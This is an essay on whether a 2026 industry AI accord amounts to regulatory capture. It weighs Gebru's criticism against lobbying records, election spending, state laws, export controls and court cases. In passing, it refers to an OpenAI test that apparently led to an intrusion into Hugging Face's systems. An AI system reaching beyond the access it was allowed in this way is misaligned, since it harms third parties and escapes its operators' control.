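Gebru told The Paper (澎湃新闻) that the signing looked to her more like a performance (*别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由*, 2026, translated from Chinese). She said that self-regulation was exactly what the companies wanted, and that people should fear the lack of real regulation instead of a fictional existential risk. In her view, the United States already had ways to hold companies responsible, but Trump had given these companies the privilege of policing themselves.

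Trump would not have disputed the last part, since he praised "tremendous self-policing" and compared the Accord to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But "privilege" is too strong if it means immunity from lawsuits.

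"Performance" is a fair description of the ceremony. It will describe the aftermath less well if companies hire auditors they would not otherwise have hired. That is doubtful for Anthropic, since it had announced its partnership with Accenture before Amodei signed. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

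An industry can gain by keeping binding rules away, which saves the cost of obeying them, or by welcoming rules that hurt its rivals more. The economist George Stigler made the second idea famous in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries often seek regulation, for instance to keep out new competitors. If a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.1% of it, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million loses half.

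Gebru told The Paper that AI companies are really telling the government not to put regulatory barriers in their way. She also said, with less emphasis, that an executive who calls a model dangerously powerful is telling officials to keep such models away from competitors.

A company can seek both gains at once because rules can differ by place or target. It might ask for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and also for a ban on foreign products. The second request is risky because officials who accept that a type of model is dangerous may act against the company that told them so, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

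### What the companies asked for

In 2025 Congress nearly granted the first kind of gain. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without any federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from the bill. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court.

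In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. The Accord resembles that partnership, except that the companies did not get relief from state law. In the same submission, OpenAI called the Chinese company DeepSeek state-controlled and recommended restrictions on Chinese models. OpenAI was thus seeking both relief from state regulation and restrictions on competitors, which is good evidence for Gebru's argument.

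Google also asked for a federal override in its submission that month. It argued that a developer often cannot see or control how others use its model, and so should not be responsible for their misuse. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ten-year ban. In July, Meta publicly refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which the other three developers signed. Within two months it was setting up political committees to support state candidates who favoured light regulation.

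Anthropic opposed the ban, and Amodei argued against it in the New York Times that June. He proposed a federal transparency law, which could then replace state laws. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI had asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European commitments instead. The law required little change from Anthropic, which had already published a safety framework of the kind it requires. Even so, Anthropic's position is hard to describe as a demand for no binding rules.

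The most direct attempt to exchange self-regulation for immunity was an Illinois bill, SB 3444. It would limit AI developers' liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion of damage. A developer that had published its own safety reports would be protected unless it had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, so victims could not sue it for a merely careless mistake. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it.

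All four companies spend heavily on federal lobbyists. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives three of the companies' figures for the first half of 2026. Meta's figure, from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), covers only the third quarter.

| Company | State AI laws | Federal override | Federal lobbying in 2026 |
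|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wanted federal or European commitments to count instead | For | $2.22 million (January to June) |
| Google | Wanted one national set of rules | For | About $6.5 million (January to June) |
| Meta | Funds candidates who favour light regulation | For | $5.9 million (July to September) |
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53 | Against a ban with no federal rules; open to an override by a transparency law | $3.53 million (January to June) |

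OpenAI's lobbying spending nearly doubled from a year earlier, and Anthropic's nearly tripled. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that spending jumped again in the third quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and regulation looked more likely. These sums show how much the companies care about the rules, but not which rules they want. Anthropic, for example, outspent OpenAI while asking for more regulation.

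### The money in the midterm elections

Election spending was far larger. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants limits on money in politics, counted over $180 million in donations from AI developers, their executives and their investors before the November 2026 elections. The center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. The money went to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors, and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

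The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators behind them. Industry money also went to a rival network that supports regulation, Public First, whose advocacy arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026.

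Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Bores. These figures come from Sledge's analysis of campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) and appear in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

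Spending on that scale against a bill's author could frighten other legislators even if it changed few votes. But the November results suggest that it achieved little. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First, which is not a neutral judge, called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups together spent $250 million and that, in competitive races, most of their money backed losing candidates.

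Gebru is right that several leading companies tried to avoid binding rules, and her word "ploy" fits OpenAI's 2025 submission well. Her stronger claim, that regulatory capture "is actually happening", depends on what governments did.

### Rules that already bind

State governments mostly did not do what OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted. California, New York and Illinois now have laws regulating the largest AI developers. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) for California and New York, and on *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, for Illinois. It also includes the federal government's most forceful action against a developer.

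| Measure | What it compels | How far it weakens Gebru's claim |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Somewhat: the state can fine a company, but the company writes the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Somewhat, for the same reason |
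| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual independent audits, starting in 2028 | Most of the three, if the auditors are really independent |
| Export controls, June 2026 | Anthropic's withdrawal of its two most advanced models | A lot on whether government can stop a company, little on liability |

Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must follow the framework it has published, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This is still a form of self-regulation, because the company decides what to promise and could respond to the law by promising less. But the law goes further than the Accord, which has no penalty.

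SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The other categories mostly concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. A face-recognition program that led to a hundred false arrests would not qualify. Gebru's complaint that talk of extinction shapes the rules is well founded here, because these laws mainly address catastrophe and do little about discrimination, working conditions or energy use.

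But they don't fit the theory that big companies want rules to crush small ones. New York uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California, so most start-ups escape the heaviest duties. The hypothetical $10 million rule would cost a company at that threshold 2% of its revenue.

New York's law shows signs of successful lobbying. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the maximum is now $1 million. Companies and investors had campaigned against the original, although the governor may also have wanted the two states' rules to match. Illinois moved in the opposite direction, with an audit requirement similar to one in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

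In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

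This is hard to reconcile with the idea that executives simply escape oversight, since few regulators ever take a company's best products off the market. It also counts against the idea that Anthropic's warnings had captured the government, since Anthropic lost its own products. But this kind of power is a poor substitute for the oversight Gebru wants. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model must meet, or whether officials apply the same one to every company. A decision about exports also does nothing for people harmed by chatbots.

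A similar worry applies to the government's own experts. Staff at the Commerce Department's centre for AI safety have been reporting informally to a White House office at its request, according to Associated Press sources in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This is political control, not necessarily capture by industry, but it gives a White House that has publicly preferred self-regulation more influence over the people who would find out whether self-regulation works.

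A consumer protection case supports Gebru's argument more clearly. In 2024 the FTC obtained an order restricting Rytr, an AI service that could write detailed fake customer reviews. The agency cancelled the order in December 2025, citing Trump's AI policy. Andrew Ferguson, its chairman at the time, is now a vice-chair of the task force that agreed the Accord's deadlines. He had opposed the case from the start because the tool also had honest uses, so the reversal may reflect a sincere view of the law. But officials still enforced existing law less strictly because of a policy of promoting AI, which is close to what Gebru describes.

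### What existing law has achieved in court

Gebru told The Paper that nobody was discussing the theft of writers' and artists' work, or the addictive effects of AI systems on children. Courts have been discussing both issues, which have led to some of the technology industry's largest payments.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. It covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 for each before lawyers' fees. A copyright owner must prove ownership and copying but not financial loss, because American law sets damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, damages could range from about $360 million to $72 billion, which explains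 why Anthropic settled.

The case was about how Anthropic got the books. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright. Authors who had not registered their books in time received nothing. The $1.5 billion payment was large, but Basu reports that Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. The payment is less than a tenth of 1% of that.

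The same prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning does reduce the company's liability, but only to shareholders, which is not what Gebru has in mind. Shareholders can sue over a serious risk that a company knew about and left out, so a lawyer would advise including the warning whether or not Amodei believed it.

Suits over harm to children are harder to win. In an ordinary negligence case, the family must prove that the company owed the child a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the harm, and what the damage was. In a product-liability case, the family must show that a defective design or inadequate warning caused the harm. Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. A suicide has many possible causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold someone else responsible for it.

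Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. Settling spares the families a trial, but it also means that no court will rule in these cases on whether the chatbot caused a death.

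The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help. A month after the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and later that year Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawsuits can therefore lead companies to change their products before any verdict, though public anger and the threat of new laws probably contributed to these changes.

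Consumer-protection law makes proof easier because a state suing over a deceptive or unfair practice can focus on what the company did and told the public, without proving why a particular child became ill. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and other jurisdictions that it had knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). Meta must also change its products for underage users. The case concerned Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots, but a state could use the same approach against an AI company.

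Advertising law is less useful against the marketing Gebru attacks. In 2024 the FTC took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The agency could test that claim against the product, but courts usually treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no sensible customer relies on, so an executive who calls a model superpowerful may be safe.

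Discrimination law has begun to reach the companies that build AI, though the suits over false arrests mostly did not. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's software screened out older, black and disabled candidates for many employers. A federal judge held in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants over 40. The plaintiffs still have to prove discrimination, which requires data that Workday holds.

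### "The chatbot said it"

Gebru fears that companies will blame their chatbots, as Air Canada has tried to do. Its chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

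The excuse failed in its pure form, but a subtler version has worked. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after a journalist received a ChatGPT response falsely stating that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make mistakes, the journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters had suffered no loss. OpenAI benefited in court from its product's reputation for unreliability, which is hard to reconcile with advertising an all-knowing machine. Gebru could cite the case to illustrate her argument. A warning is less likely to protect the company when someone reasonably relies on the answer and is harmed, as Moffatt was.

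Criminal law leaves a larger gap. The main American law against hacking prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without permission. Prosecutors could have charged a person who broke into Hugging Face. To charge OpenAI's staff, they would have to show that somebody intended the intrusion, and on the known facts the staff intended only a test. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which requires carelessness rather than intent, but it would have to prove its losses.

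### Where liability comes too late

The main weakness of relying on existing law is that it can come too late. Dozens of states sued Meta in October 2023, almost three years before the settlement and long after many of the children had been harmed. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! that "we cannot be relying on fines, or certainly even on litigation", once the harm has happened. Kak, who has much the same concerns as Gebru, wants rules that change the business model.

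Some harms never reach a court. Although the mistake could have been disastrous, the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded was not damaged, so its owners would have little to claim. People who live near a data centre may pay slightly more for electricity, but each loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A Tigrinya speaker who sees many hateful posts would struggle to prove that any one of them led to an attack.

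Liability also fails when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. If a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. This gives it a financial reason to spend on prevention only a hundredth of what the risk would justify. Insurance requirements could narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover all of it, and lawsuits would be impossible after human extinction.

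Anyone who takes such disasters seriously therefore needs rules that apply before a release. Gebru doubts that such disasters will happen, but she wants these systems tested thoroughly before anyone uses them for high-stakes decisions. Existing liability law does not require that testing for most uses.
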